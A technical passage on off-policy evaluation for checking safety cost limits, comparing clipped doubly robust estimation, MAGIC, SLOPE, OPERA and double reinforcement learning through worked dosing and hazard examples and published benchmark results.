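| High-dose harm at 0.40, low dose exact | 0.210 | 0.110 | 0.170 |

The model that predicts 0.12 for everyone shows why the rule concerns the clipped actions and not the model's overall prediction. This model alone and full DR both put the policy above the limit of 0.10. But the model's prediction is 0.08 too low for the high dose and 0.10 too high for the low dose. Clipped DR removes all of the low-dose error but only part of the high-dose error, so its average estimate is 0.086, which is within the limit.

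An analyst who has to clip can use the rule to choose a safer direction for the bias. If the analyst builds the model to overstate the cost of rarely logged actions, clipped DR will be too high on average. The analyst will then reject some acceptable policies, and needs to know enough about those actions to be sure that the model overstates their cost.

### Choosing how much to shrink

Su and colleagues derive clipping by minimising an upper limit on the mean squared error that assumes nothing about the model's quality. If the limit takes account of how well the model fits, the best weights have a smoother form:

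ρ̂ = λρ / (ρ² + λ)

The estimate equals the model's prediction at λ = 0 and approaches DR as λ grows. The weight rises with the ratio up to a point and then falls. With λ = 10, a ratio of 5 becomes 1.43 and a ratio of 100 becomes 0.10. So the estimate relies almost entirely on the model for actions that the behaviour policy hardly ever took. If people avoided those actions because they considered them dangerous, whether the policy passes depends on a model with little data on them.

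Su and colleagues choose λ and the type of shrinkage by estimating bias and variance for a range of settings and picking the setting with the lowest estimated mean squared error. They tested this in 108 conditions, which combined nine classification datasets, six logging policies, and either fixed or random outcomes. When each method used the kind of cost model that suited it, a version of their estimator that adds a margin of two standard errors to its bias estimates was best or tied for best in 56 conditions, compared with 39 for the model alone and one for WDR in its one-decision form. That version did much worse with random outcomes, so they recommend a version without the margin, which was best or tied in 27 conditions. In a separate test on ranking web pages, shrinkage reduced DR's mean squared error by a factor of at least 1.5.

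These gains are real, but minimising mean squared error makes the wrong trade between bias and variance for a cost limit. Suppose the clinic has only 100 records and the dose-blind model. Capping the ratios at 2 reduces the mean squared error from 0.0047 to 0.0032, so an analyst who minimises it would clip. But clipping also raises the chance that the point estimate falls below the limit from a little over 40% to about 90%.

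Estimating the bias from the log does not reliably prevent this. About 13% of such logs contain no high-dose patient who came to harm. In one of these logs with ten high-dose patients, clipping looks harmless because the direct estimate of the bias puts the clipped estimate 0.011 too high, when on average it is 0.049 too low.

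## MAGIC, which blends the model with the weighted estimate

One can trade bias against variance by choosing either how far to shrink the importance weights or how many steps of each episode to correct before relying on the model for the rest. Thomas and Brunskill used the second approach. Their general method, blending importance sampling and model (BIM), averages several estimates that rely on the model to different degrees, using the weights that minimise estimated mean squared error. MAGIC ("model and guided importance sampling combining") is BIM with WDR as the importance sampling estimator.

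### Partial returns

WDR adds the model's weighted one-step errors to its prediction, for every step of the episode. A partial return stops adding them after step j:

g_j = (1/n) Σ_i v̂(s_1) + Σ_i Σ_(t ≤ j) γ^(t−1) w_t [ c_t + γ v̂(s_(t+1)) − q̂(s_t, a_t) ]

At j = 0, g_0 is the model's prediction with no correction, and when j equals the episode length H, g_H is WDR. In a 20-step episode, g_2 uses the logged costs of the first two steps and the model's prediction of the remaining cost from the third state, weighted to reflect the states the target policy would have reached by then.

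The variance of a partial return usually grows with j, because the cumulative ratios become more uneven. Its bias usually shrinks, because fewer of the model's errors remain uncorrected. In a large log, the bias of g_j comes entirely from the model's one-step errors after step j. If the model misses accidents that happen late in an episode, all the shorter returns are too low.

### The mixing weights

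The blend is a weighted average of the partial returns, with weights x_j that are not negative and sum to one:

Ĵ_MAGIC = Σ_j x_j g_j

Let b_j be the bias of g_j and Ω_jk the covariance between g_j and g_k. The blend has a bias of Σ_j x_j b_j and a variance of Σ_j Σ_k x_j x_k Ω_jk. Squaring the first and adding the second gives

MSE(x) = Σ_j Σ_k x_j x_k ( Ω_jk + b_j b_k )

Finding the weights that minimise this expression is a quadratic programme, which standard software solves quickly. Thomas and Brunskill rule out negative weights to narrow the search and make the solution less sensitive to noise. The blend therefore always lies between the smallest and the largest partial return, so it underestimates the cost if every partial return does.

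The analyst has to estimate both the covariances and the biases, and the covariances are easier. Each partial return is a sum of contributions from the n episodes, so MAGIC multiplies the sample covariance of those contributions by n. This treats the contributions as independent, although they share the totals that normalise the weights. The dependence weakens as the log grows, and Thomas and Brunskill found that a bootstrap estimate of the covariances, which takes more computation, performed about equally well.

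They also note that the sample covariance does not capture the high variance of importance sampling when the average importance ratio in the log is close to zero. This happens when coverage is poor, because episodes missing from the log cannot add to its measured variability.

### A bias estimate that starts too small

The bias of a partial return is its average distance from the true cost, which is the unknown quantity. Thomas and Brunskill considered two substitutes for the true cost and rejected both. Using the model's prediction would assume that the model has no bias. Using the WDR estimate would mistake WDR's random error for bias in the other returns. They settled on a 90% confidence interval around WDR, running from l to u, and estimated each bias as the distance from the partial return to that interval:

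b̂_j = g_j − u if g_j is above the interval, g_j − l if it is below, and 0 if it is inside

The whole algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Compute the partial returns g_0 to g_H and their sample covariances.
2. Draw n episodes from the log with replacement and recompute WDR. Repeat this many times. Thomas and Brunskill used 200 repetitions and cite advice to use about 2,000.
3. Take the 5th and 95th percentiles of the results as l and u, widening the interval if necessary to include the original WDR estimate.
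4. Compute b̂_j for each partial return.
5. Solve the quadratic programme for the weights and return the weighted average.

In a short log the interval is wide, so even a badly wrong model's estimate can fall inside it and receive an estimated bias of zero. Thomas and Brunskill intended this, reasoning that variance causes most of the error when there is little data. They wanted a bias estimate that starts too small and becomes correct as the log grows, and they call it conservative. For a cost limit, it is the opposite of conservative whenever the model underestimates the cost, because the model then has the most influence when there is the least evidence against it.

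BIM provably converges to the true cost if at least one of its returns does, the cumulative ratios have an upper limit, and the estimated biases and covariances converge to the true ones. MAGIC satisfies these conditions if the log has coverage, the ratios have an upper limit, and WDR is among the returns. As the log grows, the interval narrows to the WDR estimate, which converges to the true cost, so each estimated bias approaches the true bias. All the covariances shrink to zero. Putting all the weight on WDR would then leave no error in the limit, so the best blend leaves none either.

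Like the theorem for WDR, this one gives no minimum log size. In the clinic, the log needs more than a thousand records.

### The blend in the dosing example

An episode with one decision has only two partial returns, the model and WDR. The dose-blind model predicts 0.038 for everyone, and if the analyst treats it as fixed, its prediction has no variance. Let s be WDR's standard error, b̂ the model's estimated bias, and x the weight on WDR. The estimated mean squared error is x²s² + (1 − x)²b̂², which is smallest at

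x = b̂² / ( b̂² + s² )

In the table, the WDR estimate is set to its true mean of 0.110, and the interval uses a normal approximation. The model's true bias is −0.072 in every row.

| Records | 90% interval around WDR | Estimated bias of the model | Weight on WDR | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.034 to 0.186 | 0 | 0 | 0.038 |
| 1,000 | 0.076 to 0.144 | −0.038 | 0.77 | 0.094 |
| 10,000 | 0.099 to 0.121 | −0.061 | 0.99 | 0.109 |

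With 200 records, the model's prediction is just inside the interval. MAGIC therefore treats the model as unbiased and, because the model has no variance, gives it all the weight. With 1,000 records, the interval excludes the model's prediction, but the estimated bias is only about half the true bias, and the blend is still under the limit of 0.10. The blend reaches the limit only when the log has about 1,400 records. WDR alone would have given 0.110 in every row.

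These figures use WDR's actual standard error. MAGIC's covariance formula leaves out the shared total in the weights, so it slightly overstates WDR's standard error here. Using that formula would lower the blend at 1,000 records to about 0.092.

The WDR estimate varies from log to log. With 200 records, MAGIC's estimate falls below the limit in more than 90% of logs, compared with about 44% for WDR alone. With 1,000 records, the figures are about 60% for MAGIC and a third for WDR. MAGIC is meant to minimize mean squared error, but at 200 records its error is nearly twice that of WDR.

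A better bias estimate would reduce MAGIC's mean squared error but not its false acceptances. Suppose the clinic has 200 records and knows the model's true bias and WDR's true variance. The weight on WDR that minimizes the mean squared error is then 0.71, which reduces the error from 0.0021 to 0.0015. But the blend averages 0.089, and the share of logs in which it falls below the limit rises from 44% to about 65%. As with clipping, a low mean squared error does not ensure a low rate of false acceptance, and here the two aims conflict even when the clinic knows everything that MAGIC tries to estimate.

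### Accidents late in an episode

The hazard example shows how the same conflict affects longer episodes. Suppose the model predicts no accidents. With a large log, the partial return g_j is then close to the probability of an accident within the first j steps, which is 1 − 0.99^j. This probability is 0.096 for ten steps, just within the limit of 0.10, and reaches the true cost of 0.18 only at 20 steps.

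The longer returns are also much noisier. If the behaviour policy takes the target policy's action half the time, the variance per episode with unnormalised weights is about 19 for the ten-step return and 17,500 for the 20-step return. Minimising estimated mean squared error therefore shifts weight to the shorter returns, and every return of ten steps or fewer averages less than the limit.

If the log contains no accidents, every partial return is zero, so MAGIC predicts a cost of zero, as the model does.

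### ModelFail, ModelWin and Hybrid

Thomas and Brunskill built three small test problems to show when each kind of estimator does well. They generated logs of 2 to 20,000 episodes, ran 128 trials for each size, and compared the estimates with the true value, which they found by running the target policy many times.

ModelFail tests a model that stays wrong however much data it has. An episode has two steps. The first action leads to an upper or a lower state, and the second step gives a reward of 1 from the upper state or −1 from the lower one, whatever the second action is. The agent cannot tell the states apart, so in the data the reward seems unrelated to the action taken. The behaviour policy chooses the good first action 88% of the time and the target policy only 12% of the time. Their true values are therefore about 0.76 and −0.76, but the model predicts the same positive value for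 both.

ModelWin tests the opposite case, in which a table of counts can represent the environment exactly. Episodes have 20 steps. From the starting state, one action leads to a rewarding state with probability 0.4 and to a penalised state with probability 0.6, and the other action swaps these probabilities. The agent then returns to the start. The model's estimates of the probabilities quickly become accurate, but DR and WDR remain noisy because of the random transitions and the long products of ratios.

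In Hybrid, the agent goes through ModelFail and then ModelWin, so the model is wrong for the first two steps and accurate for the other 20. Thomas and Brunskill compare this to a robot whose position is uncertain when it starts, or a tutoring system that has not yet determined what a student understands.

| Test problem | Most accurate estimator | How MAGIC did |
|---|---|---|
| ModelFail | WDR | About as accurate as WDR, and at least ten times better than DR and the model for most log sizes |
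| ModelWin | Model alone | Close to the model, but drifted away from it as the log grew |
| Hybrid | MAGIC | Error 100 to 1,000 times lower than that of earlier methods, including DR |

The errors reported here are mean squared errors. The pattern was similar whether the estimators used the full log for both the model and the correction or half of it for each. Thomas and Brunskill suspect that errors in the estimated biases and covariances cause the drift in ModelWin.

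They also tested MAGIC-B, a simpler version that can mix only the model and WDR, on Hybrid. Its mean squared error was about ten times that of MAGIC. The best estimate for Hybrid corrects the first two steps and then relies on the model, and no mixture of the model and WDR can reproduce this. MAGIC and MAGIC-B are identical in the dosing example because it has only one decision.

In ModelFail, MAGIC corrects for a model that badly overrates a poor policy, but this is limited reassurance about safety because the error is easy to detect. The model is wrong by more than 0.76, and every episode ends in either 1 or −1, so a fairly small log gives an interval that excludes the model's prediction. The clinic's model is wrong by 0.072, and only about one patient in 26 in the clinic's log comes to harm, so detecting that error would probably take a larger log.

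Hybrid is also a favourable case because the model's errors come early, when the cumulative ratios have only one or two factors. Correcting late errors requires the long products that make WDR noisy. In the gridworld with the wrong episode length, the model has errors near the end, and MAGIC usually followed WDR. But the moves and rewards in that gridworld are deterministic, which removes the noise that makes late accidents so hard to estimate.

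### How MAGIC did in later comparisons

In their benchmark, Voloshin and colleagues found no overall winner, but MAGIC was often more accurate than DR and WDR. It did best with fitted Q evaluation, or a multi-step extension of it, as the cost model. They recommend these combinations when the model is severely misspecified. They also caution that the analyst has to choose which partial returns to include, and that with limited data a good direct method often had a lower error than any blend.

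In *Adaptive Estimator Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Su, Srinath and Krishnamurthy (2020) propose selecting one partial return instead of averaging several. They point out that MAGIC underestimates mean squared error. Their method, SLOPE, avoids estimating bias. It starts with the longest return and moves to shorter ones, placing an interval of four standard errors on either side of each. It selects the last return for which all the intervals so far have a point in common. They prove that, under conditions on how bias and variance change with length, SLOPE's error is within a constant factor of the best available error bound, a stronger guarantee than convergence alone.

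A comparison of SLOPE, MAGIC, WDR and the model covered 106 conditions, with 100 repetitions of each. WDR did worst overall because of its variance, and MAGIC did slightly better than the model. SLOPE was significantly more accurate than MAGIC in 25% of conditions and significantly less accurate in 16%. On Hybrid with 500 episodes, SLOPE chose the two-step return in 90% of runs.

For a cost limit, though, SLOPE can be worse than MAGIC. With 1,000 clinic records and WDR at its true mean, the interval of four standard errors runs from 0.027 to 0.193. This interval contains the model's prediction, so SLOPE would select the model and return 0.038, whereas MAGIC returns 0.094. SLOPE assumes that a shorter return is unbiased as long as the data are consistent with that, which is dangerous when the model is too optimistic.

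*OPERA* (Nie, Chandak and colleagues, 2024) tested MAGIC's method of estimating error on simulated sepsis patients, using logs of 200 episodes. For fitted Q evaluation, the estimated mean squared error was about five times the true value in one version of the simulator and ten times in the other. For importance sampling, it was 75% too high in one version and about a seventh of the true value in the other. *OPERA* measured bias as the distance from a 50% interval around the weighted importance sampling estimate. This interval is narrower than a 90% interval, so it counts more of an estimate's distance from weighted importance sampling as bias. The overestimates therefore do not show that the original version of MAGIC is cautious.

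Their own method, OPERA, blends whole estimators and allows negative weights. It estimates each estimator's error from how much its value changes when the analyst resamples the log. In all four settings on the sepsis simulators, OPERA had a lower mean squared error than a variant that used MAGIC's bias estimate. That variant was also 0.1% to 9% worse than the best single estimator in each setting.

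The more accurate blend relied on error estimates that were too low in all four cases that Nie and colleagues report, by factors of about 2 to 60. Resampling measures an estimator's variance but not its bias. If the clinic refitted the dose-blind model to each resample, the model would appear very precise at any log size. OPERA would then give WDR a negative weight, and the blend would average about 0.022, lower than either of its two inputs. Nie and colleagues' consistency argument avoids this only by having the method fall back on a consistent estimator once the log is large.

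### Using a blend to check a cost limit

Blending does little harm when the choice of weights cannot change the decision. If all the partial returns and the upper end of WDR's interval are well below the limit, every blend is too. Blending is also reasonable for deciding which of several policies to test on separate data, because a mistake there wastes effort but does not put a dangerous policy into use.

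The case is stronger when the analyst knows where in the episode the model is reliable. For example, an engineer may know that a robot's position is uncertain only for the first two steps and that the later dynamics are well understood. The engineer could then sensibly choose the two-step return, and fix that choice before looking at the cost estimates. The clinic has no such knowledge, and its model is least reliable for the most important dose.

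A small change would make MAGIC more cautious. The analyst can measure every bias from the upper end of the interval, including WDR's own, instead of from the nearest end:

b̂_j = g_j − u

With 1,000 records, u is 0.144, so the model's estimated bias becomes −0.106 and WDR's becomes −0.034. The quadratic programme then puts all the weight on WDR and returns 0.110, as it does with 200 records. If the model predicted 0.16, the blend with 200 records would also be 0.16. So the model can raise the estimate but can lower it only slightly.

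MAGIC still gives a point estimate, but a safety decision needs an upper bound. A valid bound for a blend must allow for any bias consistent with the data. With 200 records, WDR's interval extends to 0.186, so the model's prediction of 0.038 could be too low by as much as 0.148. Adding 0.148 to the prediction gives 0.186 again. The model can tighten the bound only if the analyst has separate evidence of how far it might underestimate the cost. Methods based on model uncertainty try to provide this evidence.

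## Efficient estimation with state-visitation ratios

Products of importance ratios cause much of the noise in DR and WDR, and MAGIC limits it by correcting fewer steps. Another way to reduce the noise is to replace each product with a single ratio that compares how often the two policies reach a given state and action. This can greatly reduce the variance, provided that the recorded state contains everything relevant about the past. The best accuracy any estimator could achieve with a given log helps show how large the gain can be.

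### Influence functions and efficiency bounds

In a large log, most estimators behave almost like an average over the records:

Ĵ ≈ J_c(π) + (1/n) Σ_i φ(record i)

Statisticians call φ the estimator's influence function. It has mean zero, and φ/n is roughly how far one record moves the estimate, so the estimator's variance is close to Var(φ)/n. The efficient influence function is the one with the smallest variance among those possible under a given set of assumptions. Its variance is the efficiency bound, and an estimator that reaches the bound is efficient.

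In the dosing example, the efficient influence function is ρ(c − q), where q is the true harm rate of the dose the patient received. With 1,000 records, each high-dose patient who is harmed raises the estimate by 5 × 0.80 / 1,000 = 0.004, and each one who is unharmed lowers it by 0.001. The function's variance is 0.405, which gives a lower bound of 0.020 on the standard error. DR with exact harm rates reaches this bound. In a large log, the simple model that fits a separate harm rate to each dose also reaches it.

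The dose-blind model's standard error of only 0.006 is below the bound because the bound covers only regular estimators, whose large-sample error stays the same when the true probabilities change by amounts too small to detect. This restriction excludes useless estimators such as one that always returns 0.11, which has no variance. It also excludes the dose-blind model, which is right only if the dose makes no difference to harm. An analyst who assumed this would face a lower bound. Stronger assumptions generally lower the bound, but Jiang and Li warn that every assumption made in evaluation also makes the estimate less credible.

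### The bound when the whole history matters

Jiang and Li therefore began with almost no assumptions. They defined the state as the entire history of observations and actions, so two episodes share a state only if they have been identical so far. For this case they derived the Cramér-Rao bound, a lower limit on the variance of an unbiased estimator in a model with finitely many parameters, which here are the probabilities of each next observation after each history and action. To simplify the algebra, they placed the only cost at the end of the episode and left out discounting.

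Their proof uses matrix algebra, but a short argument leads to the same formula. Take one history followed by one action, which the behaviour policy produces with probability P_b and the target policy with probability P_π. A log of n episodes contains about nP_b examples of it. The average cost-to-go after those examples has a variance of Var(v)/(nP_b), and the target policy gives that average a weight of P_π. The contribution to the variance of the estimated cost is then P_π² Var(v)/(nP_b). Since P_π/P_b is the cumulative ratio, adding up all histories gives

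n × variance ≥ Var( v(s_1) ) + Σ_t E_b[ ρ_1:t² Var( v(s_(t+1)) | s_t, a_t ) ]

where v(s_(H+1)) is the final cost. DR with a perfect model has exactly this variance, so the noise that DR leaves in place is part of the problem when the whole history matters.

*Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* extends the result to continuous states and to costs at every step. The efficient influence function is the DR formula, evaluated at the true cost-to-go and true ratios, minus J_c(π). Knowing the behaviour policy does not lower the bound, because the target policy's cost does not depend on the behaviour policy.

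This bound generally grows exponentially with episode length H. If the log importance ratio averages at least κ per step under the target policy, and outcomes stay random, the bound grows at least as fast as e^(κH). For the clinic's two doses, κ is 0.51, which gives a factor of about 27,000 over 20 steps. No regular estimator can avoid this growth without using more structure.

### Marginal ratios in place of products

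In a Markov decision process, two episodes that arrive in the same state by different routes have the same prospects, so the analyst can treat them alike. The marginal ratio does this:

μ_t(s, a) = P_π( s_t = s, a_t = a ) / P_b( s_t = s, a_t = a )

It equals the average of the cumulative ratio ρ_1:t over logged episodes that are in state s and take action a at step t. Under the Markov assumption, the efficient influence function has the same form as before, with μ_t in place of ρ_1:t:

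φ = v(s_1) − J_c(π) + Σ_t μ_t [ c_t + v(s_(t+1)) − q(s_t, a_t) ]

and the efficiency bound becomes

Var( v(s_1) ) + Σ_t E_b[ μ_t² Var( c_t + v(s_(t+1)) | s_t, a_t ) ]

The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so this bound is never above the previous one.

If M is the largest marginal ratio, the bound is at most M times the variance of an episode's total cost under the target policy, because μ_t also converts averages under b into averages under π. An efficient estimator therefore needs at most about M times as many episodes as a direct trial of the policy. If no step costs more than C, the bound is at most M C² H², which for fixed M grows with the square of the episode length.

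The gain is large in the hazard example. Suppose again that the behaviour policy takes the target policy's action half the time, and that its other action is safe and leaves the state unchanged. The cumulative ratio can reach about a million, but the marginal ratio never exceeds 2, because nearly every episode is still in the same state at each step.

| | Variance bound per episode | Episodes needed for a standard error of 0.04 |
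|---|---|---|
| Whole history matters | 17,000 | More than 10 million |
| Markov assumption | 0.28 | About 180 |

The bound describes large logs, though. The log in the original example had 60 visits to the dangerous state and action, equivalent to about six of these episodes. With probability 0.55, such a log contains no accident, and an efficient estimator then returns zero, as the simulator did. The count-based simulator is itself an efficient estimator in this example.

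### How much the state has to remember

The size of the gain depends on how many different histories lead to the same state. Suppose a patient receives 20 doses, and the two policies choose each one independently with the clinic's probabilities. The second moment of one step's ratio is

0.1 × 5² + 0.9 × 0.556² = 2.78

and the second moment of the product over 20 steps is 2.78^20, or about 7 × 10^8.

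| What affects harm | What the state must include | Second moment of μ_20 |
|---|---|---|
| The current dose only | Nothing | 2.78 |
| The current and previous doses | The previous dose | 7.7 |
| The number of high doses so far | That number | About 7 × 10^8 |

The last row shows no gain because any two histories with the same number of high doses have the same cumulative ratio, so averaging over them changes nothing. Many safety costs depend on accumulated exposure, such as radiation, fatigue or wear on a machine. Marginal ratios may help much less with these costs than with dangers that depend only on the current situation.

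### The double reinforcement learning algorithm

Double reinforcement learning (DRL) puts estimates of both unknown functions, q and μ, into the efficient influence function. It takes its name from double machine learning, a similar method for estimating treatment effects.

1. Divide the episodes at random into K folds, with K at least 2.
2. For each fold, fit q̂ and μ̂ on all the other folds.
3. For each episode in the fold, use those fitted functions to compute

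 v̂(s_1) + Σ_t γ^(t−1) μ̂_t(s_t, a_t) [ c_t + γ v̂(s_(t+1)) − q̂(s_t, a_t) ]

4. Average the results over all n episodes.

This is the DR formula with marginal ratios, and steps 1 and 2 are cross-fitting. Jiang and Li's k-fold DR uses the same procedure with cumulative ratios. They tested it in experiments but did not analyse its efficiency, which *Double Reinforcement Learning* later established. A larger K leaves more data for fitting the functions. Averaging the estimates from several random splits can reduce the variance further without adding bias.

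An analyst who uses the same data for fitting and correcting needs a limit on the complexity of the fitted functions, which is hard to verify for many modern learning methods. With separate folds, the fitted functions only need to approach the true ones fast enough.

Fitted Q evaluation or any other regression can supply q̂. For the marginal ratio, the analyst can use

μ_t(s, a) = ρ_t × ω_t(s), where ω_t(s) = E_b[ ρ_1:(t−1) | s_t = s ]

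so a regression of the earlier steps' cumulative ratio on the current state gives ω̂_t. With a small number of states, this is simply the average cumulative ratio among the episodes in that state. Those ratios can be extremely noisy late in an episode, so the products come back in through the fitting step. Their noise disappears from the theory as the log grows, but it can be serious in a log of ordinary size. An alternative starts with ω̂_1 = 1 everywhere and repeatedly regresses ω̂_t × ρ_t on the next state. It carries visiting frequencies forward through the episode, much as fitted Q evaluation carries costs backward.

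Marginalised importance sampling uses marginal ratios without a cost model, averaging Σ_t μ̂_t c_t. *Double Reinforcement Learning* shows that, with the common ways of estimating μ̂, this estimator's variance is above the efficiency bound and depends on which of them the analyst chooses. DRL, which also uses the cost model, has the same large-sample variance with any of them, provided the estimates converge fast enough.

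### Why the bias is a product of two errors

Cross-fitting allows the proof to treat q̂ and μ̂ as fixed functions. Suppose first that μ̂ is exactly right. Weighting by μ_t turns an average over the log into an average over the target policy's episodes, so the DRL estimate has the mean

E_π[ v̂(s_1) + Σ_t γ^(t−1) ( c_t + γ v̂(s_(t+1)) − q̂(s_t, a_t) ) ]

q̂(s_t, a_t) and v̂(s_t) have the same average under π, so the predictions cancel from one step to the next and leave the true cost for any q̂.

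Now let μ̂ be wrong as well. The mean changes only through the weights, so the whole bias is

bias = Σ_t γ^(t−1) E_b[ ( μ̂_t − μ_t ) × e_t ]

where e_t is the model's average one-step error given the state and action:

e_t(s, a) = E[ c_t + γ v̂(s_(t+1)) − q̂(s_t, a_t) | s_t = s, a_t = a ]

If q̂ is exactly right, e_t is zero everywhere, and so is the bias. Otherwise, each term in the bias is an average of the error in the visitation ratio times the error in the cost model. The absolute value of each average is at most the product of the two errors' root mean squares.

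Suppose both root mean square errors are 0.1 with 10,000 episodes. The bias at each step is then at most 0.01, which is about 1/√n. In the direct method, an error of 0.1 in the cost model can bias the estimate by the full 0.1.

This explains why fourth-root rates are enough. If each error shrinks slightly faster than n^(−1/4), their product shrinks faster than n^(−1/2), the rate at which the standard error shrinks. The bias then becomes negligible relative to the standard error, and DRL reaches the efficiency bound. A fourth-root rate is slow, since halving the error takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times at the n^(−1/2) rate. Many flexible learning methods can achieve it if the true function is smooth enough. The two errors can also shrink at different rates, as long as their product shrinks faster than n^(−1/2).

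The theorem requires both fitted functions to converge to the truth. If only one does, the estimate still converges to the true cost, but it may do so more slowly and need not reach the efficiency bound. The sign of the product of their errors also matters when checking a cost limit, because the estimate is too low on average if μ̂ understates how often the target policy reaches the situations whose danger the model underestimates.

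*Double Reinforcement Learning* also gives an error bound for a finite log. In the hazard example with 1,000 episodes, the bound's main term is about 0.056 at 95% confidence. The remaining terms shrink faster but contain constants that the theorem does not specify, so an analyst cannot use the bound to compute a guaranteed upper limit on the cost.

### When the state omits something relevant

Unlike the cumulative ratio, the marginal ratio depends on the Markov assumption. Suppose each patient now gets two doses, chosen independently with the usual probabilities. A patient who receives two high doses is harmed with probability 0.6, and nobody else is harmed. The target policy gives two high doses to a quarter of patients, so its true cost is 0.15, above the limit of 0.10.

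If the record of the second visit omits the first dose, DRL compares patients only by their second dose. In the log, one in ten patients with a high second dose also had a high first dose, so the harm rate among all patients with a high second dose is 0.06. The target policy gives half of patients a high second dose, so the estimate centres on 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.03. With 1,000 records, a 95% interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.05, and the clinic would confidently accept the policy.

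The cost model's errors average zero for each second dose, and the marginal ratios are correct for the state as recorded. Double robustness does not help here, because both functions rely on the same incomplete state. An estimator with cumulative ratios gives two high doses a weight of 25, and its estimates average 0.15, although its standard error is 0.06 without a cost model.

Adding the first dose to the state would fix the problem. *Semiparametric Double Reinforcement Learning with Applications to Long-Term Causal Inference* (van der Laan, Hubbard and colleagues, 2025) suggests including recent values or summaries of the history for this reason. Each addition raises the marginal ratios, and once the state contains the whole history they equal the cumulative ones. An analyst who wants a narrow interval therefore has a reason to leave parts of the history out, which is worrying when the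 interval is used to decide whether a policy is safe.

Even in a true Markov process, cumulative ratios are more dependable in one respect when the behaviour policy is known, because the analyst can compute them exactly but has to estimate marginal ratios.

### Simulated tests of DRL

*Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* tests the method on a simulated process with 31 decisions, one continuous state variable and two actions. The behaviour policy takes one action about half the time, and the target policy takes it about a fifth of the time. To make a component wrong, the experimenters fitted it to the square of the state variable instead of the variable itself. The table shows root mean square errors over 50,000 repetitions, each with 4,500 episodes.

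| | Both parts right | Cost model wrong | Marginal ratios wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.43 | 10.8 | 0.43 |
| Importance sampling | 20.2 | 20.2 | 20.2 |
| Marginalised importance sampling | 21.5 | 21.5 | 53.5 |
| DR with cumulative ratios | 6.6 | 34.4 | 6.6 |
| DRL with marginal ratios | 0.43 | 5.5 | 0.44 |

When the cost model was right, DRL's error was almost the same as the model's, while DR's was 15 times as large. When the cost model was wrong, DRL had about half the error of the model alone. With only 1,500 episodes, however, its error was 10.3, barely below the model's 10.8. Correct marginal ratios guarantee that the correction works with enough episodes, but in this test 1,500 were too few for it to help much.

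DRL had a smaller advantage on two standard tasks, Mountain Car and Cliff Walking. Cliff Walking is a gridworld in which stepping off an edge brings a large penalty. The figures are root mean square errors over 1,000 repetitions.

| | Cliff Walking, 500 episodes | Cliff Walking, 1,500 episodes | Mountain Car, 500 episodes | Mountain Car, 1,500 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 2.63 | 1.01 | 4.30 | 3.30 |
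| Importance sampling | 18.8 | 7.64 | 6.85 | 3.41 |
| Marginalised importance sampling | 12.8 | 5.55 | 6.82 | 3.40 |
| DR with cumulative ratios | 3.78 | 0.098 | 3.72 | 1.82 |
| DRL with marginal ratios | 1.44 | 0.075 | 3.53 | 1.69 |

With 1,500 episodes, DRL's error was 23% lower than DR's in Cliff Walking and 7% lower in Mountain Car. The behaviour and target policies were very similar, acting at random 80% and 90% of the time respectively, so cumulative ratios were fairly harmless. The gain in Mountain Car may also have been smaller because visitation ratios are difficult to estimate when the state is continuous. All the tests used a known behaviour policy, and none had a rare accident as its only cost.

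### Systems that run without a fixed end

Some systems, such as a power grid or a warehouse robot, have no natural last step. In *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation*, Kallus and Uehara (2019) derived efficiency bounds for discounted costs over an unlimited future. They considered a log of N episodes with T steps each, under different assumptions about the environment.

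| Assumption | Best possible mean squared error shrinks as | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| The whole history matters | 1/N | Cumulative ratios grow more slowly than γ^(−t) |
| Markov, with dynamics that change over time | 1/N | Marginal ratios grow more slowly than γ^(−t) |
| Markov, with constant dynamics | 1/(NT) | Bounded visiting ratios and fading dependence on the past |

Without the Markov assumption, the bound can be infinite. If the clinic's dosing continued forever, with independent choices and equally random outcomes at every step, step t would contribute an amount proportional to (2.78 γ²)^t. The sum of these contributions is infinite for any discount factor γ of 0.6 or more, and most applications use values much closer to 1.

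Constant dynamics help because every step of every episode then provides information about the same transition probabilities. The analyst no longer needs a separate ratio for each step. Let ω(s) be the discounted share of time that the target policy spends in state s, divided by that state's share of the log. With n = NT logged steps, the DRL estimate of the total discounted cost is

Ĵ = E[ v̂(s_1) ] + 1/(1 − γ) × (1/n) Σ ω̂(s) ρ [ c + γ v̂(s′) − q̂(s, a) ]

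The bias is again a product of the errors in ω̂ and q̂, and fourth-root rates are sufficient here too. Kallus and Uehara also show that a similar estimator that subtracts v̂(s) instead of q̂(s, a) has a higher variance even with perfect inputs, and is correct only if the behaviour policy's probabilities are correct.

A single long record can be enough if the effect of early events fades quickly. Ordinary cross-fitting does not work on one record because neighbouring stretches depend on each other. Kallus and Uehara therefore split the record into four consecutive quarters and evaluate each one with functions fitted on a non-adjacent quarter.

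This result does not cover an accident that stops the system permanently, because a single record then contains at most one accident and no useful data after it. Estimating the probability of such an accident requires many separate runs or a system that someone resets after each accident.

### Putting structure on the cost-to-go function

Even the Markov bound is large if the target policy spends much of its time in states that are rare in the log. Van der Laan and colleagues point out that this can happen in a randomised trial. Random assignment ensures that both treatments appear in the log, but a short trial may never reach the states that years of treatment would produce.

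One solution is to restrict the cost-to-go function. For example, a company may have a huge log from its current system and a small one from a new system. The analyst can leave the current system's cost-to-go unrestricted and assume that the new system's cost-to-go differs from it by a linear function of a few features. The log then needs enough information about those features, but it may cover many individual states poorly. Restricting only the costs or only the transitions does not relax the coverage requirement in this way, because the full state-visitation ratio still appears in the efficiency bound.

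Van der Laan and colleagues show that, if the restriction is correct, the bound contains a projected ratio, which can be much smaller than the full ratio because it balances the two policies only in the respects that the restricted class can express. The most efficient version weights each record inversely to the variance of its one-step outcome. They tested the method on a simulated experiment with 81 states, 5,000 people in the treatment group and four times as many controls. The last row shows ordinary DRL for comparison, using the exact state-visitation ratios, which no analyst would have in practice.

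| | Standard deviation, good overlap | Standard deviation, weak overlap | Coverage of 95% intervals, weak overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted, equal weights | 0.023 | 0.208 | 94.5% |
| Restricted, efficient weights | 0.021 | 0.151 | 94.5% |
| Unrestricted, exact ratios | 0.026 | 0.379 | 87.5% |

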